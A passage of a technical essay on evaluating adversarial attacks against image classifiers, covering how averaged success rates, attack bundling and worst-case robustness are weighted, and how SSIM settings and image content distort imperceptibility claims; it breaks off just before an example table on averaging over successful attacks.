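Every average success rate has the form

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ

where the s values are success rates and the weights w add up to 1. What the result means depends on what the researcher averages over:

| Averaged over | What the average estimates |
|---|---|
| Images | The share of similar images that the attack would break |
| Models | The attack's success against a model picked at random from the list |
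| Defences | Its success against a target that uses one of the listed defences at random |
| Datasets | Its success on one of the listed datasets, picked at random |
| Attacks | How often a model fails if the attacker picks an attack at random |
| Threat models | How often a model fails if the kind of attacker is random too |

The average over images is the most reliable. The images are usually a random sample from a large test set, so their average estimates the success rate on the whole set, with a known sampling error. Researchers choose models, defences and datasets by hand, so an average over seven models describes those seven and may not apply to others.

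An average success rate can still be informative when one attack does better than another on every model, because its average is then higher however the models are weighted. DASH's five-condition average is the highest of the eight attacks on all seven models, and never below 96.98%, so DASH ranks first under any weighting of them. The weights matter for attacks that win on some models and lose on others, such as CW and DiffAttack.

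### Three models, three models and one

Only one of the seven models classifies ImageNet, so a plain mean over the models gives ImageNet one seventh of the weight and each CIFAR dataset three sevenths.

Here is an invented case in which that decides the winner:

| | Each CIFAR-100 model | Each CIFAR-10 model | ImageNet model | Mean over models | Mean over datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 80 | 80 | 50 | 75.7 | 70.0 |
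| Attack B | 77 | 77 | 65 | 75.3 | 73.0 |

Attack A leads by 3 points on the CIFAR models and trails by 15 on ImageNet. If ImageNet has weight v, A's average lead is 3(1 − v) − 15v, which is positive only when v is below one sixth. A therefore leads by about 0.4 points when v is one seventh, but trails by 3 when v is one third.

In Nafi and colleagues' results, which attack has the higher average depends on whether each model or each dataset counts equally. They don't report a mean over models, but one calculated from their table puts CW ahead of DiffAttack, 80.97% to 80.39%. If each dataset counts equally, DiffAttack leads, 82.34% to 81.87%. Both gaps are under 0.6 points, so the two attacks are probably about equally good overall. Their results differ more by dataset, with CW leading by 5.6 points on CIFAR-100 and trailing by 2.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on ImageNet.

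Neither weighting is right by default. Giving each dataset equal weight suits a claim that an attack works across datasets, but it lets a single ImageNet model (a rather weak one here) determine a third of the result. Pooling all the images would instead make CIFAR-10, with 10,000 images, count twice as much as ImageNet, with 5,000, only because its test set is larger. Reporting a separate mean for each dataset avoids the problem and takes up hardly any more space.

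### Averages over attacks

The DEEPSEC platform rated defences by their average result over many attacks. Carlini objects that security requires a worst-case analysis. An attacker will use whichever method works, so the failure of ten other methods doesn't protect the defender.

DEEPSEC's averages led to wrong conclusions about particular defences. On CIFAR-10, a defence called NAT had the highest "average security", although earlier attacks had shown it to be less robust than Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training under every distance measure. The DEEPSEC team also described all the defences as "more or less" effective, but according to Carlini, most have 0% robustness against the best known attacks.

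Some of the averages also mix threat models. Carlini explains that a reported robustness of 60% would then mean that an attacker fails 60% of the time if they pick ℓ∞ with probability 50%, ℓ2 with 45% or ℓ0 with 5%, and then pick a random attack of that kind. Suppose a defence is 60% robust under each of the three distances. If its robustness under ℓ0 dropped to zero, the average would fall only to 57%, even though anyone willing to make large changes to a few pixels would now always succeed.

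Taking the best attack's success rate instead of the mean is better, but it can still be too low. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends combining the attacks image by image, which is called attack bundling. (CleverHans is a public library of attacks.) Here is a small example:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | broken | – | – | broken |
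| Image 2 | broken | broken | – | broken |
| Image 3 | – | – | broken | broken |
| Success rate | 67% | 33% | 33% | 100% |

The mean success rate is 44% and the best attack's is 67%, but an attacker who tries all three breaks every image. Let s(a, x) be 1 if attack a breaks image x, and 0 if it doesn't. The two worst-case figures are

best single attack: maxₐ [ meanₓ s(a, x) ]

bundled attacks: meanₓ [ maxₐ s(a, x) ]

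A bundle's average success rate can't be lower than that of any attack in it, because the bundle does at least as well as each attack on every image. The gap between the bundle and the best single attack can approach 100 percentage points. In Goodfellow's extreme case, each of n attacks breaks a different one of n images, so the best single attack has a success rate of 1/n and the bundle has 100%.

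Carlini and colleagues recommend the same per-example rule. Without it, a paper can report that one defence is more robust against attack X and another against attack Y, which is useless if X is strong and Y is weak. But they concede that the best single attack often gives a result very close to the result from all the attacks combined.

The strongest attack in a bundle can do almost as well as the whole bundle. In *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025), Pan, Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack's four attacks separately on the CIFAR-10 model Cui2024. The strongest, Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio loss, reduced accuracy to 67.78%. All four together reduced it to 67.73%, a difference of five images in 10,000, but used about eight times as many forward passes. On Zhang and Xu's 2020 defence, the gap was more than one percentage point. Bundling therefore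 matters most for unusual defences, which researchers can't always identify in advance.

Bundling also assumes that the attacker can try several attacks on an image and see which work. A white-box attacker can do this on a private copy of the model. It is harder for an attacker who has only a few seconds, or who faces a randomized model, where an image that worked once may fail the next time.

Goodfellow still sees a use for reporting each attack's results separately. If gradient-based attacks fail and transfer attacks succeed, the model probably obscures its gradients, and a single figure for all the attacks combined would hide that.

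### Does the worst-case rule apply to rankings of attacks?

The per-example rule is meant for judging defences. It gives all the attacks in the bundle one joint score, so it can't rank them. Ranking attacks requires knowing how well each one works alone, over a range of targets that the attacker doesn't control. Carlini and colleagues point out that no attack is strongest on every model, because each relies on assumptions about the model it attacks. Averaging over targets is a legitimate way to summarise that variation. An attacker who already knows the target can look up the result for that model instead of using the average.

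I think this reply is right as far as it goes, but it does not rescue every average.

 

An average success rate over models or defences can be informative if its weights are stated. An average over threat models is still hard to interpret when comparing attacks, because an attack built for one distance is at a disadvantage under another.

Results for individual images are also useful for ranking, because they show what each attack adds to the others. Pan and colleagues propose the CR Attack, which temporarily exceeds the perturbation budget during its search and returns to it before the end. They compared it with AutoAttack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images:

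| | Cui2024 | Wang2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label under both attacks | 3,227 | 3,264 |
| Wrong only under the CR Attack | 18 | 15 |
| Wrong only under AutoAttack | 0 | 5 |
| Right label under both | 6,755 | 6,716 |

The top row includes images that the models got wrong before any attack. Adding AutoAttack to the CR Attack breaks no additional images on Cui2024 and five on Wang2023. The two success rates alone would show a lead of 0.18 points on one model and 0.10 on the other, but not that the attacks break nearly all the same images.

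Pan and colleagues then reran AutoAttack on the 18 images with 100 random seeds. It failed every time on 10 images and succeeded between 5% and 47% of the time on the other eight, so 100 AutoAttack runs combined would have broken those eight. They did not report the same test for the CR Attack, which may also have succeeded by chance on some of these images.

DASH raises a similar issue, since it mixes ten older attacks. Nafi and colleagues found that its learned weights gave a higher success rate and better SSIM than random weights. But the figure for random weights is an average over 100 draws, whereas training searches for a good mixture. The best of the 100 draws, chosen on separate images, would be a stronger baseline. Another would be to run all ten attacks on each image and keep the successful result with the highest SSIM.

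### Minimums, ranks and win counts

Researchers can summarise a table with statistics other than the mean. These figures come from the five-condition averages in the DASH comparison, with AutoAttack's ImageNet average corrected to 88.68. The table omits the two weakest attacks, DI-FGSM and PI-FGSM++, but the ranks include them.

| Attack | Mean over models | Mean over datasets | Lowest of seven models | Mean rank among eight |
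|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | 98.74 | 98.35 | 96.98 | 1.00 |
| CW | 80.97 | 81.87 | 74.78 | 2.71 |
| DiffAttack | 80.39 | 82.34 | 73.38 | 3.29 |
| AutoAttack | 75.55 | 78.47 | 65.68 | 4.43 |
| DiffPGD | 72.78 | 72.66 | 52.68 | 5.29 |
| AdvAD | 72.60 | 76.00 | 56.98 | 4.57 |

DASH ranks first and AutoAttack fourth in every column. CW and DiffAttack swap places once, and so do DiffPGD and AdvAD. DiffPGD and AdvAD are almost level in the first column but more than three points apart in the second.

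The minimum over models is useful to someone who needs one attack that never does badly, for instance as a standard test for new defences. It ignores every model except the hardest, which can differ between attacks. DASH's lowest result is on ImageNet, while the other five attacks in the table have theirs on the CIFAR-10 model Bartoldson2024. One very robust model could also give all the attacks nearly the same minimum, which would then reflect little of how they differ on other models.

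Mean ranks keep one easy or difficult model from dominating, but they discard how far apart the attacks are. The attacks ranked second, third and fourth are within 1.3 points of each other on ImageNet but almost 10 points apart on Bartoldson2024. Adding another attack to the table can also change a mean rank, as it can change AttackBench's global optimality.

A win count is an even simpler summary. Pan and colleagues report that the CR Attack had a higher success rate than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 models (54 of 60 for CIFAR-10, 28 of 30 for CIFAR-100 and 13 of 15 for ImageNet).

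The margins are small, though. Pan and colleagues list results for 50 of the models, and the median margin is 0.09 points, or nine images in 10,000. On two CIFAR-100 models, the CR Attack won by one image. Only three margins exceed 0.3 points, and two of those are on defences from the same 2023 paper. The largest is 0.71 points.

The win count is good evidence that the CR Attack is usually at least slightly stronger, since luck would rarely produce 95 wins out of 105 even if many of the models are related. But it doesn't measure how much stronger the attack is, and it leaves out the reduction in computation, which is probably the more important result. On average, the CR Attack needed 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack.

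A full table omits the least and lets readers apply their own weights, but few people will recalculate a ranking from the 56 rows of the DASH comparison. A reasonable compromise is to print the full table along with one mean per dataset, the number of wins and the median margin. If the order of two attacks changes between these summaries, authors shouldn't claim that either is better overall.

### How far the worst case can be from the average

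*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) measured the gap between average and worst-case robustness for 16 CIFAR-10 models. It used nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, for 180 combinations. The types included the usual ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, colour shifts, and "elastic" attacks, which warp the image.

Some of these attacks are much harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues compared each model with a reference:

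score = 100 × (model's accuracy under the attack) / (reference accuracy under the attack)

The reference is a ResNet-18 trained against that attack. If the reference has an accuracy of 60%, a model with 30% scores 50 and one with 3% scores 5. Those two scores average 27.5, and the worst is 5.

The best average score of any model was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was only 3.30. These scores are ratios to a reference accuracy, which can't exceed 100%, so every model had an accuracy of at most 3.3% under some attack, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes.

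The two scores also rank the models differently. The three best models by worst-case score were fourth, fifth and sixth by average. When Dai and colleagues trained a network for longer, its average score generally rose even as it became less robust to elastic attacks, which lowered its worst-case score.

The worst case here is the lowest accuracy under any single attack. Counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack could lower the accuracy further but not raise it. The worst case depends on which attacks and strengths are included, and one very strong attack can determine it. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the exact scores are mainly of historical interest.

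*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) gives inconsistent figures for the gap between average and worst-case robustness for ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. The abstract puts the gap at 23.5 points. In the results section, however, 23.5 points is how far the worst case falls below robustness under ℓ∞ alone. The average over several norms is 12.3 points below that same ℓ∞ figure, so the gap between average and worst case is 11.2 points, less than half the figure in the abstract.

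Talluri's results call for caution for other reasons too. Talluri gives 23.5 both as the mean over ten models and as the gap for one of them, Wang2023. Talluri also lists Pang2022 with a robust accuracy of 71.07%. In Pan and colleagues' table, that accuracy belongs to a 2023 model by Peng and others, and the two models by Pang and others have 63.35% and 61.04%.

The choice of attacks and budgets can also make an average misleading. Talluri used three attacks for ℓ∞, two for ℓ2 and only one for ℓ1, so the models may be less robust under ℓ1 than they appear. The ℓ∞ budgets go up to 0.3, and Carlini and colleagues note that noise of 0.2 already makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. If the average includes the largest budgets, they lower it for reasons that have little to do with robustness.

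The direction of Talluri's result is plausible, because we have no particular reason to expect models trained against ℓ∞ attacks to resist ℓ1 attacks. The size of the gap is much less certain. It is safest to rank attacks separately for each norm, as AttackBench does.

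## How is SSIM computed, and why does the same change score differently on different images?

An attack that adds random noise of 8/255 can lower the SSIM to about 0.5 on a photo of clear sky but leave it above 0.95 on a photo of gravel. An attack's average SSIM therefore depends on the photos as well as the attack, and the formula shows by how much.

### The formula

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, compare two images patch by patch. For a patch x of the original and the matching patch y of the altered image, let μ be the mean value, σ the standard deviation (the patch's contrast) and σxy the covariance. The score has three parts:

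luminance: l = (2μxμy + C1) / (μx² + μy² + C1)

contrast: c = (2σxσy + C2) / (σx² + σy² + C2)

structure: s = (σxy + C2/2) / (σxσy + C2/2)

Multiplying them gives

SSIM = (2μxμy + C1)(2σxy + C2) / [(μx² + μy² + C1)(σx² + σy² + C2)]

The constants are C1 = (0.01L)² and C2 = (0.03L)², where L is the range of possible pixel values (255, or 1 for images scaled to 0–1). They keep the fractions stable where a patch is almost black or almost flat. Wang and colleagues call the values 0.01 and 0.03 somewhat arbitrary.

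The patch is an 11 × 11 window that moves across the image one pixel at a time. Pixels near its centre count more, following Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. The SSIM of the whole image is the unweighted mean over all window positions.

Lightning AI's *Structural Similarity Index Measure (SSIM)*, the documentation of a widely used library, gives an example that compares images of random values between 0 and 1 with copies scaled by 0.75. The means are 0.5 and 0.375, so the luminance part is 0.3751/0.3907 = 0.960. The contrast and structure parts together also come to 0.960. The product is about 0.922, and the library returns 0.9219.

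### What random noise does to the score

Suppose an attack adds +ε or −ε to each value of a patch at random, with no clipping at black or white, and that the noise is unrelated to the picture. Then, on average:

- the mean stays the same, so the luminance part is 1
- the covariance of the two patches is σ², the variance of the original
- the variance of the altered patch is σ² + ε²

Putting these into the formula gives

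SSIM ≈ (2σ² + C2) / (2σ² + ε² + C2)

With L = 1, C2 is 0.0009, and the scores are:

| Contrast of the patch (σ) | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat) | 0.785 | 0.478 | 0.186 |
| 0.02 | 0.874 | 0.633 | 0.302 |
| 0.05 | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.600 |
| 0.1 | 0.988 | 0.955 | 0.841 |
| 0.2 | 0.997 | 0.988 | 0.954 |

A flat patch with noise of 4/255 has a lower SSIM than a patch with contrast 0.1 and four times as much noise. In *Understanding SSIM*, Nilsson and Akenine-Möller (2020) found the same pattern in a computer-generated picture, where SSIM was very high around strong edges even though the noise there was about as large as elsewhere.

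Suppose two photos receive the same ±8/255 noise. One is 30% flat and the other is 70% flat, and the rest of each has a contrast of 0.1. The first has an SSIM of 0.81 and the second 0.62. A team whose sample happens to include more photos with large flat areas, such as sky, snow or studio backgrounds, will therefore report a lower SSIM for the same attack.

Which attack ranks first can also depend on the images. Suppose attack A adds noise of 4/255 everywhere, and attack B adds 16/255 to half of the patches, textured ones where possible. On a half-flat, half-textured photo (σ = 0.1), A scores 0.89 and B scores 0.92. On a fully textured photo, A scores 0.99 and B still scores 0.92.

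### When the assumptions fail

Real attacks follow the classifier's gradient, so their changes depend on the image. For a patch of contrast 0.1, this dependence has a fairly small effect on SSIM. A change with the same variance as the ±8/255 noise scores 0.965 if it strengthens the patch's pattern and 0.937 if it weakens the pattern, compared with 0.955 for unrelated noise.

SSIM depends heavily on whether neighbouring pixels change together. If an attack raises every value in a mid-grey patch by 8/255, the contrast doesn't change and only the luminance term falls, to 0.998. Random noise of the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 size scores 0.478 on a flat patch. Smooth changes therefore lower SSIM less than fine-grained changes of the same size.

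Wang and colleagues demonstrated this on a photo of boats that they damaged in five ways, always with a mean squared error of 210 (a typical change of 14.5 steps out of 255). Wang and colleagues measured these scores:

| Type of change | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Brighter or darker throughout | 0.990 |
| Stretched contrast | 0.917 |
| Scattered black and white pixels | 0.775 |
| Blur | 0.705 |
| JPEG compression | 0.695 |

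They also searched directly for the highest and lowest SSIM at a fixed mean squared error. Starting from a noisy image with an SSIM of 0.30, they reached 0.93 and −0.54. An attack that has SSIM in its loss, as DASH does, can also raise SSIM without reducing the mean squared error, so a higher SSIM from such an attack needn't mean that it changed the image less.

The formula doesn't hold in dark and bright areas, because clipping changes the noise. On a black patch, clipping removes the downward half of the noise, since no value can go below 0. The remaining half raises the patch's mean from zero, where the luminance term is very sensitive, and the score falls to about 0.23. On a white patch, clipping also removes half of the noise, but the score is about 0.79. So the same attack scores much lower on a night scene than on a snow scene.

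Finally, the Gaussian weights make the window behave as if it contained only about 28 independent pixels. As a result, the scores for individual windows scatter around the values in the table, and the average for a flat grey patch at 8/255 is closer to 0.49 than 0.48.

### What image size does

The window is always 11 pixels wide, about a third of the width of a CIFAR image and a twentieth of the width of a 224-pixel ImageNet image. On CIFAR, one window can contain a dog's head and some of the background, which gives it plenty of contrast. On ImageNet, it might contain only a bit of fur or wall. The same noise therefore tends to score lower on ImageNet, but the usual ImageNet budget is only half as large, which raises the score. For example, a patch of contrast 0.1 scores 0.955 at 8/255, and one of contrast 0.05 scores 0.960 at 4/255. Which effect is larger on real photos varies from photo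 to photo, so a higher SSIM on ImageNet doesn't show that an attack is gentler there.

Nilsson and Akenine-Möller compared a smooth ramp from dark to light with its mirror image at several sizes. Although only the size changed, the structure part of SSIM was 0.86 at 256 × 256 pixels, −0.10 at 64 × 64 and −0.90 at 16 × 16. At 256 pixels, the brightness changes so little within one window that the constant in the formula dominates and pulls the value toward 1. At 16 pixels, the slope is steep enough to outweigh the constant, so the opposite directions of the two ramps bring the value close to −1.

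Enlarging the images before computing SSIM can also raise or lower the scores. Suppose we enlarge a CIFAR image to 224 × 224 pixels by copying each pixel into a 7 × 7 block. Within the SSIM window, much of the noise then becomes small shifts in brightness, which lower SSIM only slightly. The score for a flat grey area with noise of 8/255 rises from 0.49 to about 0.70. But the score for a gentle brightness gradient with a contrast of 0.05 falls from 0.86 to about 0.75, because the window now covers much less of the gradient and so captures little of its contrast.

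Shrinking the images before computing SSIM usually raises the score when they differ by fine-grained noise. Averaging each 2 × 2 block cuts the noise variance to a quarter, which is equivalent to halving ε. A flat patch with noise at 8/255 then scores 0.79 instead of 0.48. Scale can also affect the scores of compressed photos. Four compressed photos on a page of test images titled *SSIM* score between 0.73 and 0.90 at one viewing scale and between 0.53 and 0.69 at another.

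Wang and colleagues actually recommend shrinking large images first. In *The SSIM Index for Image Quality Assessment*, their web page, they give the factor as

F = max(1, round(N/256))

where N is the height or width in pixels. For 32 and 224 pixels F is 1, so nothing happens. For 384 pixels, which some vision transformers use, F is 2. At 299 pixels it depends on whose formula one follows. Wang and colleagues round 299/256 to 1, but Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, give a version common in other quality measures that rounds up, to 2. With that version, noise of 4/255 on a flat patch would score 0.94 instead of 0.79.

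### Value range and colour

Zhang, in *Evaluation of SSIM*, notes that researchers sometimes report different SSIM results on the same test data, and blames different implementations and forgotten shrinking. The value range, L, can do even more damage. These scores are for random noise of 8/255 on colourless patches, calculated from the formula:

| Setting | Flat patch | Patch with σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
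| Correct range, each colour channel separately | 0.478 | 0.955 |
| Correct range, converted to greyscale first | 0.672 | 0.979 |
| Images in 0–1, L = 2 | 0.785 | 0.960 |
| Images in 0–1, L = 0.5 | 0.186 | 0.954 |
| Images in 0–1, L = 255 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Images in 0–255, L = 1 | 0.000 | 0.953 |

With L = 255 on images scaled to 0–1, C1 and C2 are much larger than the other terms in the formula. Even a completely black image and a completely white one would have an SSIM of 0.87. An average of 0.9999 for a visible attack is a good reason to check this setting. The opposite mistake, using L = 1 on images scaled to 0–255, is harder to notice because textured patches keep nearly the right score and only flat ones score far too low.

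Library defaults make these mistakes easy. According to scikit-image's *skimage.metrics* page, the library assumes a range of 2 for images stored as decimal numbers, to allow for values from −1 to 1. The developers recommend always giving the range. If the user gives no range, Lightning AI's library uses the largest value minus the smallest value in the data. Two batches of images can then have different constants, and a batch of low-contrast photos is scored more harshly than one that contains both black and white. The default in Posit's *op_image_ssim* is 1, which is wrong for images in 0–255.

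The handling of colour affects SSIM because averaging the three channels into one grey value cancels part of any noise that differs between them. Wang and colleagues convert to greyscale. The page for TensorFlow's *tf.image.ssim* also describes true SSIM as defined only on greyscale, but the function doesn't convert colour images, so by that definition its score for them isn't true SSIM. According to Venkataramanan and colleagues, the video tool FFmpeg weights brightness at 0.8 and each of two colour channels at 0.1.

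An attack can score much higher when SSIM is computed on greyscale versions of the images. If it raises red by 8 steps and lowers green by 4, the grey value changes by less than a twentieth of a step, and the SSIM stays at almost 1. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller used this effect to build pairs of clearly different colours that score about 0.99, and they advise against using SSIM on colour images at all.

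### Windows, borders, constants and rounding

Venkataramanan and colleagues compared 13 versions of SSIM with default settings. FFmpeg uses an 8 × 8 window with equal weights and moves it four pixels at a time, while TensorFlow uses the Gaussian window. Several others differ in how they treat image edges.

Venkataramanan and colleagues checked how well each version's ordering of 3,000 damaged pictures matched people's ratings. The rank correlations ranged from 0.605 to 0.755, so the versions must put the same pictures in different orders, though the correlations don't show how much the SSIM values themselves differ. Three versions that shrink large images first had correlations of 0.742 to 0.755, and none of the others exceeded 0.683. In scikit-image, switching from the Gaussian window to equal weights changed the correlation only slightly on these pictures (0.628 against 0.639) but by a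 large amount on a set of videos (0.549 against 0.668).

Two SSIM implementations can give different results even when their listed settings match. Venkataramanan and colleagues list MATLAB and TensorFlow with the same kind of window, no shrinking and the same treatment of borders, but on another set of pictures the two implementations' correlations were 0.848 and 0.925. The cause is unclear, so a paper should name the software as well as the settings.

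The handling of image borders matters most for CIFAR. The original code uses only windows that fit entirely inside the image, which leaves 22 × 22 positions on a 32 × 32 image. The outer five-pixel frame contains 53% of the pixels but gets only about 10% of the total weight. On a 224-pixel image, the frame has 9% of the pixels and 1% of the weight. An attack that concentrates its changes near the edges of CIFAR images would therefore get a misleadingly high score. A version that pads the image, for instance with zeros, would score the same attack quite differently.

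Researchers rarely change the constants 0.01 and 0.03, and Wang and colleagues found that SSIM was fairly insensitive to them. Baker, Pinard and Hammerling (2022), in *On a structural similarity index approach for floating-point data*, found an exception while comparing maps of climate data before and after compression. When they reduced the 0.03 almost to zero, the SSIM of a temperature map fell from 0.9999 to 0.993, while that of a rainfall map fell from 0.99 to 0.75. Changing the 0.01 had no visible effect. The rainfall map may have been more sensitive because it probably has large areas with hardly any variation, and by the noise formula, the score in such areas depends almost entirely on C2.

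Rounding to 8 bits can make a change larger or smaller. A change of 0.6 steps becomes a full step, while one of 0.4 steps disappears. Rounding has little effect on most attacks with a budget of a whole number of steps, since many of their changes are exactly at the limit. It affects minimum-norm attacks such as CW more. Since rounding can also undo the misclassification, authors should measure SSIM and success on the same rounded images.

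Many of these choices matter less when comparing attacks within one table, because they affect every attack, though not equally. DASH's SSIM leads over CW on CIFAR-100 are so small that switching to greyscale could easily reverse them. SSIMs from two papers can be safely compared only if both papers used the same images and settings.

### What a paper must state

To let another team reproduce its SSIM, a paper has to give at least:

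- the library, its version and the exact function call
- the value range of the images and the L passed to the function
- the size of the images when SSIM was computed, and any enlarging or shrinking beforehand
- the window's type, size and standard deviation, and the treatment of borders
- whether the score is for greyscale or an average over colour channels
- the constants, if they differ from 0.01 and 0.03
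- whether the authors clipped and rounded the images first, and whether they measured success on those same images
- which images the average covers (all attacked images or only successes), with a list of them

To match Wang and colleagues in scikit-image, for example, a user has to turn on Gaussian weights, set their standard deviation to 1.5, turn off the "sample covariance" option and specify the value range. The user also has to convert the image to greyscale and shrink it if it is large. Authors could publish one original image, one altered image and the pair's SSIM score, so that readers could test their own code before comparing averages.

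## Does a high SSIM show that an attack is hard to see?

Authors report SSIM as evidence that people wouldn't notice an attack. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, lists it among the usual measures of imperceptibility and adds that researchers only sometimes run studies with people. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) takes a higher average SSIM to mean that an attack is less perceptible.

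*RAID* (2025) is more careful because it presents its SSIM scores as measured distortion and makes no claim about what people can see. Its images, altered to test detectors of AI-generated pictures, have an average SSIM of 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255.

The claim that a high SSIM shows an attack is hard to see could mean that an attack with an SSIM of 0.95 is invisible, or only that it is harder to see than one with 0.93. Ranking attacks requires only the second, weaker claim.

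### Why SSIM might do better than ℓ∞

People notice noise more easily on clear sky than on gravel. SSIM reflects this difference and ℓ∞ doesn't.

Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, tested whether the location of a change affects how easily people notice it. They showed 35 participants 240 pairs of ImageNet pictures for five seconds each and asked whether the two pictures were identical. A third of the pairs were identical, a third contained a picture altered by an iterated version of FGSM, and a third contained a picture altered only in regions with a lot of detail. On average, participants called fewer than half of the iterated FGSM pairs identical, but more than half of the pairs with changes only in detailed regions.

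The changes in the second kind were harder to see but not invisible. In Göpfert and colleagues' test, participants called these images and their originals identical less often than pairs that really were identical. This contradicts the researchers' conclusion that people don't perceive the difference.

Equal ε doesn't make attacks equally visible either. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people looked at 40 images, ten from each of four attacks with ε = 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of one attack's images, 54% of another's and about 30% of each of the other two. These rates show large differences between the attacks, but not how often people would notice them in ordinary use, because the rates had to average 50%.

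### Where SSIM and the eye disagree

Both studies give evidence against ℓ∞, but neither result is a test of SSIM. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller looked for images on which SSIM fails and found that it exaggerates differences near black. By the formula, a black image and a nearly black one (2/255) score only 0.62 despite looking almost the same, while a white image and an obviously different light grey one (204/255) score 0.98.

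SSIM can also be misleading for fine patterns. A checkerboard of single black and white pixels looks like plain grey from far enough away, but its SSIM with plain grey is about 0.004. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller also added a faint checkerboard of ±6 steps to a photo and compared the result with the same photo with the opposite checkerboard added. SSIM was negative in many places, although they thought the difference had little or no visual impact. They judged visibility themselves, so their examples show that SSIM can fail but not how often.

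Another problem is that measures like SSIM can't handle small rotations and shifts. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter found this in 2018, and *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) cites their finding. A photo moved sideways by a few pixels looks much the same but can have a much lower SSIM.

Hameed and György also inspected adversarial CIFAR-10 images and found that the changes weren't truly imperceptible even at an SSIM of 0.95 or more. The highest average on any CIFAR model in the DASH comparison is 0.954, so the scores in that comparison don't show that the changes are invisible. The two scales may differ, though, because Hameed and György describe SSIM without its moving window, and their images would probably score lower with the standard window.

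### Two studies with opposite results

*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) compared SSIM with people's ratings. The researchers attacked 12 ImageNet photos with six methods at five strengths each, which gave 360 altered images. Eighteen people saw each one beside its original and rated the change from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The table shows how closely several measures followed the average ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers fitted a curve before calculating the linear correlations.

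| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAD (best of those tested) | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| ℓ2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.517 | 0.645 |

SSIM did far better than ℓ∞, but ℓ2 ordered the images slightly better than SSIM did. Fezza and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ℓp norms in general are unsuitable. PSNR is a logarithmic version of the mean squared error, so it ranks images of the same size in the same order as ℓ2.

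These correlations are high partly because the images ranged from untouched-looking to badly damaged. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, a correlation r becomes

r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

in a set of images whose SSIM scores are only u times as spread out. With r = 0.936 and u = 0.1, that is 0.26. Seven of the eight attacks on the first CIFAR-100 model in the DASH comparison have an average SSIM between 91 and 95, a narrow range. Averaging over 1,000 images removes some of the scatter, but not an error that affects all of an attack's images in the same way.

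Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) found much weaker agreement in *SCOOTER*. They asked 346 people to rate ImageNet photos one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Each participant saw 50 unaltered photos and 50 altered by one of six attacks to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Three of the attacks change colours, and three use diffusion models.

None of the six attacks produced images that passed as unmodified. AdvPP, the least noticeable, had an average rating of −0.52, while unaltered photos in the same experiment averaged 0.59. Fazlija and colleagues had set 0.2 as the largest acceptable gap. DiffAttack, presumably the same attack as in the DASH comparison, averaged −1.39, although its designers aimed for visual similarity.

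They then compared 15 similarity measures with the ratings, photo by photo. For SemAdv, an attack that shifts hue and saturation, SSIM had the lowest rank correlation with the ratings, 0.071, while a measure called TOPIQ reached 0.459. For the other five attacks, no measure, SSIM included, had a correlation above 0.27.

Noisy ratings explain part of this. The NCF attack had 3,050 ratings spread over 1,839 photos, fewer than two each, which pulls every correlation towards zero. But SemAdv's photos had about nine ratings each, and TOPIQ's result shows that a better score was possible, so SSIM's poor handling of colour is a more likely reason there.

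The two studies also differ in their questions and in the kinds of change they tested. Fezza and colleagues' noise attacks resemble CW and PGD, and SSIM may well be good enough to tell a weak version of such an attack from a strong one. There is little evidence that it can show whether a noise attack is harder to see than one that recolours or regenerates the picture.

### Invisible, unsuspicious or still the same object

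A change is invisible if someone with both pictures can't tell them apart. It is unsuspicious if someone who sees only the altered picture has no reason to doubt it. It preserves the label if people would still name the same object. A red car repainted blue is easy to tell from the original, but it is unsuspicious and still a car. Coarse noise over a photo of a dog is suspicious, but the photo still shows a dog.

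SSIM compares a picture with its original, so a high score is at best evidence that the change is invisible. Someone who moderates uploaded photos never sees the originals, so Fazlija and colleagues' ratings of images shown one at a time are more relevant to that case than Fezza and colleagues' ratings of pairs.

An attack's success rate is valid only if the picture's correct label stays the same. Hameed and György ran PGD at several budgets on a robust CIFAR-10 model, and its accuracy fell from 47.23% at 8/255 to 8.70% at 20/255. But some of the altered pictures of airplanes and deer looked like a frog, a dog or a bird. If the classifier answers "frog" for a picture that looks like a frog, it is right, but its answer is counted as an error.

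The researchers judged by eye, without participants, that an SSIM of about 0.7 was enough to keep the class recognisable. A minimum SSIM may therefore be more useful for removing ruined images than for proving that changes are invisible. For an attack such as DASH, whose three stages could together change a pixel value by 21/255, it would be sensible to have several people label a sample of the altered images.

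### Averaging over successes

Guo and colleagues define average SSIM over successful adversarial examples only. This compares attacks on different images. Here is an invented example with five images, where a dash means that the attack failed:

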